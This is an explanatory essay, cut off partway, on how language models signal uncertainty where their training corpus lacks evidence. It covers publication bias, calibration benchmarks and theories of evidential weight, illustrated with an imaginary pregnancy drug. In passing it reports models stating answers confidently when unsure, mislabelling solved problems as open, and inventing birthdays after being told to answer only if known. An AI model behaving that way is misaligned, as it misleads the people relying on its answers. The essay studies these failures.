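# How language models should signal uncertainty where their training corpus has no evidence

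## What does it mean for a training corpus to hold no evidence?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. It learns to do this from a body of text called its training corpus. For today's large models, the corpus includes much of the public web, many books and a good part of the scientific literature. People ask these models scientific and medical questions every day, including questions that no scientist has investigated. A corpus records what people studied and wrote down, but it contains no general list of what nobody studied, so an answer about an untested drug has to be based on text about other things. Statistics and the theory of knowledge, as well as computer science, bear on whether a model can recognise that situation and how it should signal it to the person asking.

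Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run the corpus through the model and adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. The parameters do not store a full copy of the corpus. A fact that occurs in thousands of documents leaves a strong trace in them, but a fact from one obscure paper may leave no recoverable trace. In post-training, the developers adjust the same parameters further, using example conversations and rewards for answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. Most of a model's behavior as an assistant comes from this stage, including how readily it responds that it has no answer.

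Confidence here means the probability that an answer is right. Researchers estimate it from the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, by asking the model for a percentage, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 are correct, it is calibrated at that level; if only 50 are correct, it is overconfident.

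The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, combines confidence and correctness in one number. For each answer, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) and square the difference. The score is the average over all N answers, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A model that puts 70% on every answer and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it is right just as often but puts 90% on every answer, it scores 0.25. A third model with the same overall accuracy sorts its questions into an easy half, where it gives 95%, and a hard half, where it gives 45%. If it is right at exactly those rates, it scores about 0.15. This model and the one that always gives 70% are both perfectly calibrated, so the score is needed to distinguish them.

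A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for example with "I don't know". Its answer rate is the share of questions it answers. Developers can also add retrieval, in which a program searches documents when a question is asked and gives the model what it finds, so the answer need not come from the parameters alone.

### One drug in five evidence states

Take velarin, an imaginary migraine drug, and the question whether it causes high blood pressure in women who take it during pregnancy. The evidence state of a question is how much evidence is available at a given moment and which way it points. For velarin it might be any of these:

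- Twenty trials agree. In all of them, high blood pressure is more common among women on velarin than among women on placebo, a dummy pill.
- Ten trials find harm and ten do not. This is conflicting evidence. If velarin did nothing, chance would produce a statistically significant harm in about one trial in forty, so ten out of twenty suggests a real effect that depends on something, perhaps the dose or the stage of pregnancy.
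- There is one small trial, with 40 women. Three of the 20 on velarin developed high blood pressure and one of the 20 on placebo. The difference is ten percentage points, but the margin of error is roughly eighteen points either way.
- Large trials find no effect. Among 12,000 women the rate is 5% in both groups, with a margin of less than one point. This is evidence of no effect.
- No trial exists. This is missing evidence: no study or record bears directly on the question.

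The word "uncertain" applies equally well when trials conflict, when there has been only one small trial, and when there has been none, and a probability of 50% might too. But a doctor would act differently in each case. If trials conflict, it makes sense to ask why they differ. If there has been one small trial, the obvious next step is a larger one. If there has been none, the only evidence is indirect, from animal studies, related drugs, or people who were not pregnant. That evidence may be good or poor, but it does not directly test the question asked.

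In ordinary medical English, the phrase "no evidence" is ambiguous. "There is no evidence that velarin raises blood pressure in pregnancy" is true both when large trials have found no such effect and when nobody has looked. For a related reason, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) use separate labels for "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect" in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*

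### Five causes of ignorance

A model may have no sound answer about velarin for several reasons. The simplest is that nobody ran a study. A company may also have run one and not published it because it disliked the result. A published study may be missing from the corpus because it is behind a paywall, appeared after the developers stopped collecting text, or exists only in a language they collected little of. Even if the study is in the corpus, the model may not have learned anything usable from it. Finally, some questions have no definite answer. A trial can't settle whether velarin is "safe enough", because that depends on how much risk a woman will accept for fewer migraines.

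Corpus silence means that no text in the training corpus bears directly on a question. This can happen because nobody did a study, because a study was never published, or because a published paper was never collected for the corpus. The corpus may look exactly the same in each case. If the corpus contains a relevant paper but the model didn't learn it, the corpus does hold evidence, though the person asking may get the same bad answer. The causes differ most in what could fix them.

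| Cause | The model | A literature search | A new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody did a study | Can only reason from indirect evidence | Can show that nothing has turned up | Repairs it |
| Researchers did a study but did not publish it | Cannot repair it, unless the corpus includes trial registries or regulators' files | Fails in journals; may succeed in registries and regulators' files | Repairs it, at the cost of repeating work |
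| The published study is not in the corpus | Can use the study if retrieval finds it | Repairs it | Unnecessary |
| The study is in the corpus but the model did not learn it | May do better with more training or with retrieval | Repairs it | Unnecessary |
| The question has no definite answer | Can point out what the question leaves open | Cannot repair it | Cannot repair it |

The table assumes that someone has already identified why the evidence is missing, which is often hard to determine. A search can come back empty because nobody did the study or because nobody published it.

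### What nobody studies

It is close to normal for a drug to have no trial in pregnancy. Bilinski and Emanuel (2025), in *Fewer than 1% of United States clinical drug trials enroll pregnant participants*, examined 44,160 randomised drug trials posted between 2008 and 2023 on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry. All were open to women between 18 and 45 and likely to fall under registration rules. Only 362, or 0.8%, included pregnant women; 75% excluded them and the other 24% did not mention pregnancy. The share that included pregnant women was still 0.8% in 2023.

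Most of the 362 trials concerned childbirth, premature labour or conditions of pregnancy itself. Only 19 dealt with chronic conditions such as asthma or depression, the group that would include a trial of a migraine drug like velarin. Bilinski and Emanuel counted 116 trials on erectile dysfunction in the same registry.

A different sample gives a similar result. *Inclusion of women who are pregnant, lactating, or of reproductive potential* (Moayad, Mihan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 4,616 trials that companies submitted for regulatory approval between 2019 and 2023, of which 1.1% included pregnant women. Trials usually exclude them to protect the fetus, a concern that goes back to thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe abnormalities in about 10,000 babies around 1960. Sponsors may also think the market too small to justify the risk. Some exclusions are sound, for instance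 where a drug has a known or plausible risk to the fetus, but the paper also cites a set of 367 industry trials, of which 348 excluded pregnant women without giving a reason. International and European regulators released a draft guideline on including pregnant women in June 2025.

Doctors treat pregnant women largely on the basis of indirect or weak evidence, which can mislead. For example, an international trial in women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, found that high-dose folic acid does not prevent it, although observational studies had suggested that it does.

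Biology research has a similar imbalance. Of the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, most have tens to low hundreds of publications, while a few have thousands or more than ten thousand, according to *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). In *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all proteins have equal shares) to 1 (one protein has everything). They divided each publication among the proteins it mentions, in proportion to the mentions, and added up each protein's shares. The coefficient was 0.85 in 2022, barely below the 0.87 of 2013. The average protein had the equivalent of 277 publications and the median protein 34.

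Early attention to a gene also leads to later attention. *Human genes* (Dunham, 2018) describes an analysis by Stoeger and colleagues in which the 16% of genes that already had publications before 1991 drew 49% of the publications of 2015. Stoeger's group found that the importance of these genes partly explains the concentration, but that it remained far out of proportion after they allowed for importance.

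Eswaran and colleagues found that little-studied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active, and active in fewer tissues. The gaps are therefore not a random sample of biology, and a model that extrapolates from well-studied genes to little-studied ones is applying what it learned to genes of a somewhat different kind.

Some of this neglect happens when scientists write up their results. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, 44% of the genes that a US National Institutes of Health programme had identified as promising targets in Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on that disease. They might still appear in the body of a paper or in a supplementary table, so a corpus of full papers and their data might contain evidence linking them to the disease that a corpus of abstracts would lack.

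### Studies that never reach the journals

The best-known measurement of unpublished work concerns antidepressants. A company seeking approval for a drug in the United States must report its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results, so the FDA's files list nearly all of them. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared those files with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients.

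The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as negative or questionable. A reader of the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 (94%) of them apparently positive, whereas the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

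Those proportions would make mixed evidence about velarin look reassuring. Suppose ten trials find harm and ten do not, and the sponsors treat findings of harm as the antidepressant makers treated failed trials. About six of the harmful results would stay unpublished, three would be published as reassuring and one would be published openly. The journals would then show fourteen trials, thirteen of them reassuring. A model trained on those journals could report the literature accurately and still be badly wrong about the drug, and its corpus would show no gap. This is only an illustration, since the antidepressant study measured whether drugs worked, not their side effects.

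Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were reported as positive, and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%) were reported openly, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The update counts 4 of 37 older negative trials as openly reported, where the 2008 abstract has 3 of 36.) The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half, and vanished when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They credit rules on trial registration and a change of culture, though four drugs of a single class are thin evidence for a general trend. In any case, a corpus contains the older literature as well as the newer.

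The largest count covering trials of all kinds comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?* (2024) combines 204 studies that followed 165,135 trials, and finds that 53% had published their results in a journal. The odds of publication were 2.7 times as high for trials with positive results as for the rest, and the positive results were published sooner, after an average of 2 years rather than 2.6. So for a while after a round of trials ends, the published results are more positive than they will be later, and a corpus collected then keeps the more positive version.

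Some of the other 47% may have results on a registry. The headline of TranspariMED's *Cochrane review*, an article on a website about trial reporting, describes these results as "not made public", but the review's lead author, Marian Showell, explains in the article that she and her colleagues left out studies that counted only results posted on a registry. Registries hold many results that journals lack. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2013) examined 594 drug trials with results on the registry and found no journal article for half of them. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* later found a smaller gap, with 72% of trials having a publication of some kind and 84% having results in some form. Whether a model has evidence about a trial therefore depends partly on whether developers include registry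 entries in the corpus or let the model search them.

### Empty reviews and gaps in words

People sometimes search for evidence and record that they found none. A systematic review is a search for every study on a question under rules set in advance, and if no study qualifies, it is called an "empty review". Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues (2012), in *Empty Reviews*, counted 376 of them among the 4,320 Cochrane reviews available in August 2010, or 8.7%. Jones (2022), in *Empty review evaluation*, found 495 among 6,488 over the following eleven years, or 7.6%. These reviews can concern everyday questions, such as whether doctors should advise people with a respiratory infection to drink more fluids, which must be among the most common pieces of medical advice.

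A review can be empty even when studies exist. Yaffe and colleagues note that the field may be too new, the question too narrow, or the reviewers' rules too strict. The empty reviews listed an average of 9.6 studies that the reviewers had examined and excluded, and one listed 124. Only 88, about 2% of all Cochrane reviews at the time, mentioned no studies at all, whether excluded, ongoing or awaiting assessment. Jones suggests that empty reviews may have later declined because reviewers became more willing to accept studies without random assignment. If so, fewer reviews were called empty even though the evidence had not changed. None of these percentages is an estimate of the share of medical questions without evidence, because reviewers choose their questions and have reason to avoid those where they expect to find nothing.

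An empty review is valuable to a language model because it states that evidence is missing, and the model can learn a sentence such as "we found no eligible trials" like any other in its corpus. Ordinary papers also report missing evidence. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) calls such gaps explicit: the text contains a cue such as "remains unknown", or a plain report that no randomised trial has tested a given therapy. Implicit gaps are those that a reader has to infer. If a compound improves a blood marker in mice, but that marker predicts little about human health, then nobody yet knows whether the compound helps patients, even if the paper doesn't say so. *GAPMAP* also counts unresolved conflicts between findings as implicit gaps, so its term covers more than missing evidence.

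Tests show that the wording of a knowledge gap affects whether a model identifies it, even when the model has the text in front of it. On biodiversity assessments, where gaps usually come with clear cue words, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of a model's finds that are correct with the share of real gaps it finds, and a perfect score is 1. In papers on COVID-19, where authors often conveyed a gap through an unusual number or a contrast between results, the best single model identified 64% of the statements marked as gaps, and most of the others identified fewer than half.

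Salem and colleagues do not count how often gaps go unstated, but unstated gaps must be far more common than stated ones. A thousand drugs, a hundred side effects and ten groups of patients make a million questions, and no author lists all the ones a trial didn't address. The pregnancy figures give a partial count. More than 10,000 of the registered trials did not mention pregnancy, and when Bilinski and Emanuel checked a random 50 of them, they found no sign that any had enrolled a pregnant woman. Treating that silence as evidence of safety assumes that any harm would have been recorded, but the trials had no way of recording it. For velarin, a corpus might hold hundreds of pages on migraine attacks and only one line on pregnancy, in a list of exclusion criteria.

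## Does good calibration show where evidence is missing?

Someone who asks a model about velarin in pregnancy can't inspect the corpus and find that single line, but they can ask how confident the model is. A low figure can be a sign of missing evidence only if models are well calibrated and a calibrated figure depends on how much evidence there is.

### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probability that the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave to a letter was close to how often that letter was right. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which is about as close as a multiple-choice test can get to checking whether a model can tell if a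 good answer exists.

The group also trained models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The researchers had a model answer each question many times, then trained it to predict the share of its answers that were right. On new kinds of questions, the predictions still separated easy from hard to some extent, but the percentages were less accurate. The predicted probabilities rose when they supplied a relevant document. Such estimates seem useful for the velarin question, although the model learned to make them only on questions that people can already answer.

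In 2023 OpenAI published calibration results for its model GPT-4, using a measure called the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin m a weight equal to its share of all N answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |share rightₘ − average confidenceₘ|

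On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training, so the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from under one percentage point to about seven. The post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses rewards based on human ratings. Some of this damage affects only the probabilities the model assigns to words. According to a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), models can state their confidence after RLHF as percentages that are more reliable than those probabilities.

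Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports covered dozens of tests, but none gave a calibration result. Most measurements of current models therefore come from outside researchers.

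### Current models

One of these outside tests includes questions that no document could answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and required a probability with every answer. Guessing among the four options and always giving 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than this guessing strategy. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

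Fifty of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models tended to give 25% as their confidence on these, and they were right more often than that, perhaps because some colours are more common than others. So current models can keep their confidence low when no record is available. But readers can tell from the wording that the kiosk question is unanswerable, while a question about a drug's side effects reads the same whether or not anyone has studied them.

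Models are much worse calibrated on harder questions. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built *Humanity's Last Exam* from 2,500 expert-written questions, chosen partly because leading models had failed them. The first models tested answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors above 80 percentage points. In August 2025, the top model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam answered 25.3% correctly, with an error of 50 points. The top model on Scale Labs' current leaderboard answers 54.8% correctly, with an error of 39. The next two answer 46.5% and 46.4% correctly, but their errors are 20 and 51, so models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in calibration.

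Measured calibration depends as much on the choice of questions as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of about 7 points on *ConfidenceBench* and 46 on the exam. The exam's metric squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which makes the figure somewhat larger, but most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were selected. If examiners keep the questions that models get wrong, they will keep many that models get wrong confidently. Errors in the answer key may also add to the difference. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* mentions a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect.

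We can therefore infer little about a model's calibration on one kind of test from its calibration on another. Three more tests from late 2026 support this with newer models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a story, paper, comment or review. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI agents' answers to factual questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model how likely it was to settle open mathematical conjectures, then had it try.

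| Task | Model | Average confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Factual questions, answers given at 90% or more | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 82% |
| Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident. When it gave a name a probability of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logic problems that required filling a gap in a proof. Calibration error was 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.27 for the slightly older Gemini 3.

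For the conjectures, the model listed 100 problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87 with no published answer. The model solved 9 of them. Choosing problems by expected success favours those whose difficulty the model underrates, which may explain part of the overconfidence. The model was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances of solving them. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, though this figure is rough because it rests on only nine successes.

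Six of the 100 problems had solutions in other people's published work, but the model listed five of those six as open, reporting that evidence was missing when it existed.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is another kind of test, which lets models abstain without penalty. It consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, and a model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions and abstained or answered partially on about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it was right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on about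 5%, and abstained or answered partially on about 37%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but it can't have been right on more than about half of the questions, or it would rank among the top three on net score.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored just above 0, meaning they were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. The questions have changed since, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise to 54 is large, especially because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

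Progress has not been steady. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In such cases, the wording of the answer does not show even the uncertainty that the model could have reported.

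### Perfect calibration with no evidence

Suppose further work removes all these errors. A model receives 200 questions of the form "Does drug A work better than drug B?" For 100 of them, ten trials favour A and ten favour B. For the other 100, nobody has compared the two drugs. In each group, A is in fact better for half the questions. The model gives a probability of 50% on all 200.

It is perfectly calibrated, both overall and within each group. Each group has an expected calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard measures need only a confidence for each question and a judgment of whether the answer was right. The two groups have the same confidences and the same proportion of right answers, so no measure that uses only those inputs can distinguish them, and neither can a user who sees only "50%".

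A model can even be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with no knowledge of the language could score perfectly on a calibration measure for pretrained models by giving every possible text the same probability. The model in the earlier example, which always gives 70%, likewise has an expected calibration error of zero. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) proves that calibration does not guarantee that confidence changes correctly when the evidence changes.

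A well-calibrated model's confidence can be far from 50% even when direct evidence is missing. Suppose that nobody has tested 1,000 drugs in pregnancy, and that 5% of them raise blood pressure. A model that answers "no" when asked whether each one does, with 95% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence has a real basis in how drugs generally behave, but no study bears directly on any of the 1,000 answers. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable sign of missing evidence, because it can also come from plentiful evidence that conflicts, while indirect evidence alone can produce high confidence.

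### The same probability before and after 100 patients

A probability distribution can show how much evidence there is, which a single probability omits. Let θ be the share of patients whose migraine attack the drug velarin stops within two hours. Before anyone has taken velarin, a reasonable probability that it will work for the next patient is 0.5. That probability is still reasonable after the drug has worked for 50 of 100 patients, but a distribution over θ can distinguish the two situations.

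The Beta distribution describes how probable each value of θ is. It has two parameters, a and b. If every value of θ is equally probable at the start, the distribution is Beta(1,1), a flat line from 0 to 1. Each success then adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. The probability of success in the next patient is the mean of the distribution, and the standard deviation measures how widely θ might range around it:

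mean = a/(a + b)

standard deviation = √[ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1))]

| Successes and failures so far | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean after one more success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 1 | Beta(2,2) | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 10 and 10 | Beta(11,11) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 50 and 50 | Beta(51,51) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.505 |

One success raises the probability by 17 percentage points when there are no earlier patients, but by only half a point after 100 patients. The standard deviation here reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Variation from patient to patient is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however precisely we know θ. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to split a model's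 uncertainty into these two parts using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

### Weight, balance and specificity

The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. He called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. In the migraine example, the evidence from the 100 patients leaves the probability unchanged but greatly increases its weight.

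The statistician I. J. Good later used "weight of evidence" to mean something quite different. His measure is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Good's weight = log [P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)]

Suppose a trial favouring drug A is twice as probable if A is better, and a trial favouring B is twice as probable if A is not better. In base-10 logarithms, each trial for A contributes +0.30 and each trial for B −0.30. Ten of each add up to zero, the same total as if nobody had run a trial. Good's measure gives the direction and strength of the evidence, so it has the same value for evenly conflicting evidence as for missing evidence, whereas Keynes's weight distinguishes the two.

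The philosopher James Joyce's *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) distinguishes three properties of a body of evidence. Balance is how strongly it favours one answer over another. Weight is how much relevant evidence there is. Specificity is how well the evidence discriminates between a hypothesis and its rivals. Fifty reports might describe high blood pressure in pregnant women who took a migraine drug, without any of them naming the drug. That is a fair amount of relevant data, but it hardly helps to tell whether the migraine drug velarin or some other drug is responsible. Counting documents on the topic would make this evidence look better than it is.

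On Joyce's account, the balance of the evidence is reflected in the probability itself, while its weight mostly affects how stable that probability is as new data come in. In the Beta figures, too, one extra patient changes the probability less when there were more patients before.

### The principle of indifference

The usual justification for giving an untested drug a probability of 0.5 is the principle of indifference. If nothing favours any of n possibilities over the others, each gets the probability 1/n. The models that gave 25% on *ConfidenceBench*'s unknowable four-option questions matched this rule.

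However, the probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the options are that velarin raises blood pressure or does not, the principle gives a probability of 1/2 that it does. If the options are that it raises blood pressure, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, the principle gives 1/3. With eight options instead of four, each possible colour for the Madrid kiosk would get 12.5% instead of 25%, although nobody would know any less about the kiosk.

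Continuous quantities cause a deeper problem, which Keynes illustrated with the volume and density of a substance. A drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it, raises the same problem. Suppose we know only that velarin's half-life in pregnancy is between 2 and 10 hours. If all half-lives in that range are equally probable, the chance that it is under 6 hours is 1/2. But we can also describe the drug's removal by its rate, which is proportional to 1 divided by the half-life. Ignoring the constant, the rate is between 1/10 and 1/2, and a half-life under 6 hours corresponds to a rate above 1/6. If all rates are equally probable, the chance of that is (1/2 − 1/6)/(1/2 − 1/10), or 5/6. The same lack of evidence therefore gives a probability of 50% or 83%, depending on whether we treat half-lives or rates as equally probable.

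Choosing a flat Beta(1,1) already applies the principle. Another common starting point, Beta(½,½), also has a mean of 0.5, but a single success moves it to 0.75 instead of 0.67. After 50 successes and 50 failures, one more success moves the mean to about 0.505 from either starting point. The arbitrary choice of starting point has a large effect when evidence is missing, and that effect nearly disappears as evidence accumulates.

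### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians, including Joyce, conclude that ignorance calls for a range of probabilities rather than a single one, a view known as imprecise probability. In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed a simple version for counts. Under a common choice for the strength of the starting assumption, r supporting cases and s opposing ones give a range from r/(r + s + 2) to (r + 2)/(r + s + 2). With no cases the range is 0 to 1, and with 50 on each side it is 0.49 to 0.51.

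With imprecise probabilities, a range that allows for every starting assumption, however strong, still covers nearly everything from 0 to 1 after any amount of data. Walley's version avoids this by limiting how strong the starting assumption can be, but that limit is another choice that the evidence does not determine.

Adam Elga objected in 2010 that imprecise probabilities can permit bad decisions. Suppose someone offers two bets on whether velarin will work for the next patient. The first pays $15 if it fails and costs $10 if it works; the second pays $15 if it works and costs $10 if it fails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. For any single probability, at least one of the bets is worth taking. But with a range from 0 to 1, each bet has an expected loss at some probability in the range, so a permissive rule allows a person to refuse both and give up the guaranteed $5. Defenders of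 imprecise probability can reply that a person should judge the two bets together, but then they need a rule for sequences of choices that goes beyond the range itself.

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed from the late 1990s, turns the same counts into three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

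With no cases, belief and disbelief are 0 and uncertainty is 1. With 50 cases for and 50 against, belief and disbelief are each 50/102, or 0.49, and uncertainty is 2/102, or 0.02. Belief is the lower end of Walley's range and uncertainty is its width. Belief plus half the uncertainty is the mean of the Beta distribution, which is 0.5 in both examples.

This notation separates several of the states of evidence that can't be told apart from a 50% probability alone. Uncertainty is high when evidence is missing but low when evidence conflicts, in which case belief and disbelief have similar values. With no supporting cases and 50 opposing ones, disbelief is 0.96.

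The formulas are reliable only if the counts are, though. In the earlier example of selective publication, ten velarin trials found harm and ten did not, but the journals showed one finding of harm and thirteen reassuring results. If findings of harm count as support, the full record gives belief and disbelief of 0.45 each and uncertainty of 0.09. The journals give belief of 0.06, disbelief of 0.81 and uncertainty of 0.13. The uncertainty is only slightly higher with the journals' counts, even though they suggest the wrong answer.

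Someone must also decide which cases count. If 5,000 people who were not pregnant have taken velarin, the uncertainty about pregnant women is 0.0004 when those people are included and 1 when they are left out. Neither figure is sensible, because those patients are indirect evidence and deserve only partial weight, and the formulas do not determine how much.

### When one probability is enough

Many Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities, would reply that a single probability is enough for a single decision. Suppose an older drug stops 55% of migraine attacks and a doctor must treat one patient. Velarin has a 50% chance of working, so the older drug is the better choice, whether that 50% is based on data from 100 patients or from none. Velarin's expected benefit is the mean of θ, and the standard deviation doesn't affect it.

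The calculation changes if the doctor can learn from the first patient before treating others. Suppose 100 more patients will follow, and the doctor can choose their treatment after seeing the first result. Giving the first patient velarin instead of the older drug lowers the expected number of successes by 0.05. If nobody has taken velarin before, a success raises its probability of working to 0.67, above the older drug's 0.55, so the doctor would give velarin to the other 100 and expect about 11.7 more successes. The first success has a probability of one half, so the expected gain among later patients is about 5.8 successes, compared with the expected loss of 0.05 on the first.

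After 50 successes and 50 failures, the same experiment is pointless, because one more success raises the probability only to 0.505. That is still below 0.55, so the doctor would keep using the older drug. Switching to velarin would take twelve successes in a row. Velarin is therefore worth trying in only one of the two situations, even though the probability was 50% in both.

This is consistent with Bayesian theory, which supplied the calculation. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected benefit can always expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before deciding. A Bayesian with a full distribution over θ therefore has the information needed for the decision, and can regard weight as a feature of that distribution. Bayesians and defenders of imprecise probability still disagree about whether any single distribution can properly represent having no evidence.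 Whichever side is right, someone who receives only "50%" from a model has no distribution, and so can't work out whether a trial would be worth running.

Keynes asked whether we should prefer to act on whichever of two equal probabilities is backed by more evidence, and found it hard to say how much more evidence to gather before acting. The calculation for velarin gives an answer, but only because it assumes a starting distribution, a number of later patients and a known downside to trying the drug. In pregnancy, the downside includes possible harm to the woman and the fetus, which nobody has studied either.

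## Why do language models answer where their corpus is silent?

Models often give a definite answer without showing any of the doubt that an answer of "50%" would. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Researchers call a model's plausible false statements hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attribute them to the statistics of pretraining and the way developers grade models afterwards. Another cause is that models learn when to write "I don't know" from text, and the places where people write it don't reliably match the gaps in a corpus.

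### From generating text to recognising errors

It might seem that a model trained only on true statements would produce only true statements. To show why it would not, Kalai and colleagues start from a different task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half the texts in this task are valid ones from the source of the training corpus, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. A classifier has to label each text as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the rule is to label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. A model that does badly at this task must also generate errors:

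error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures a kind of miscalibration.

Suppose, for example, that the corpus does not contain a certain woman's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. That label is wrong only for the true date, but the true date makes up half of the task, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. Since δ is zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

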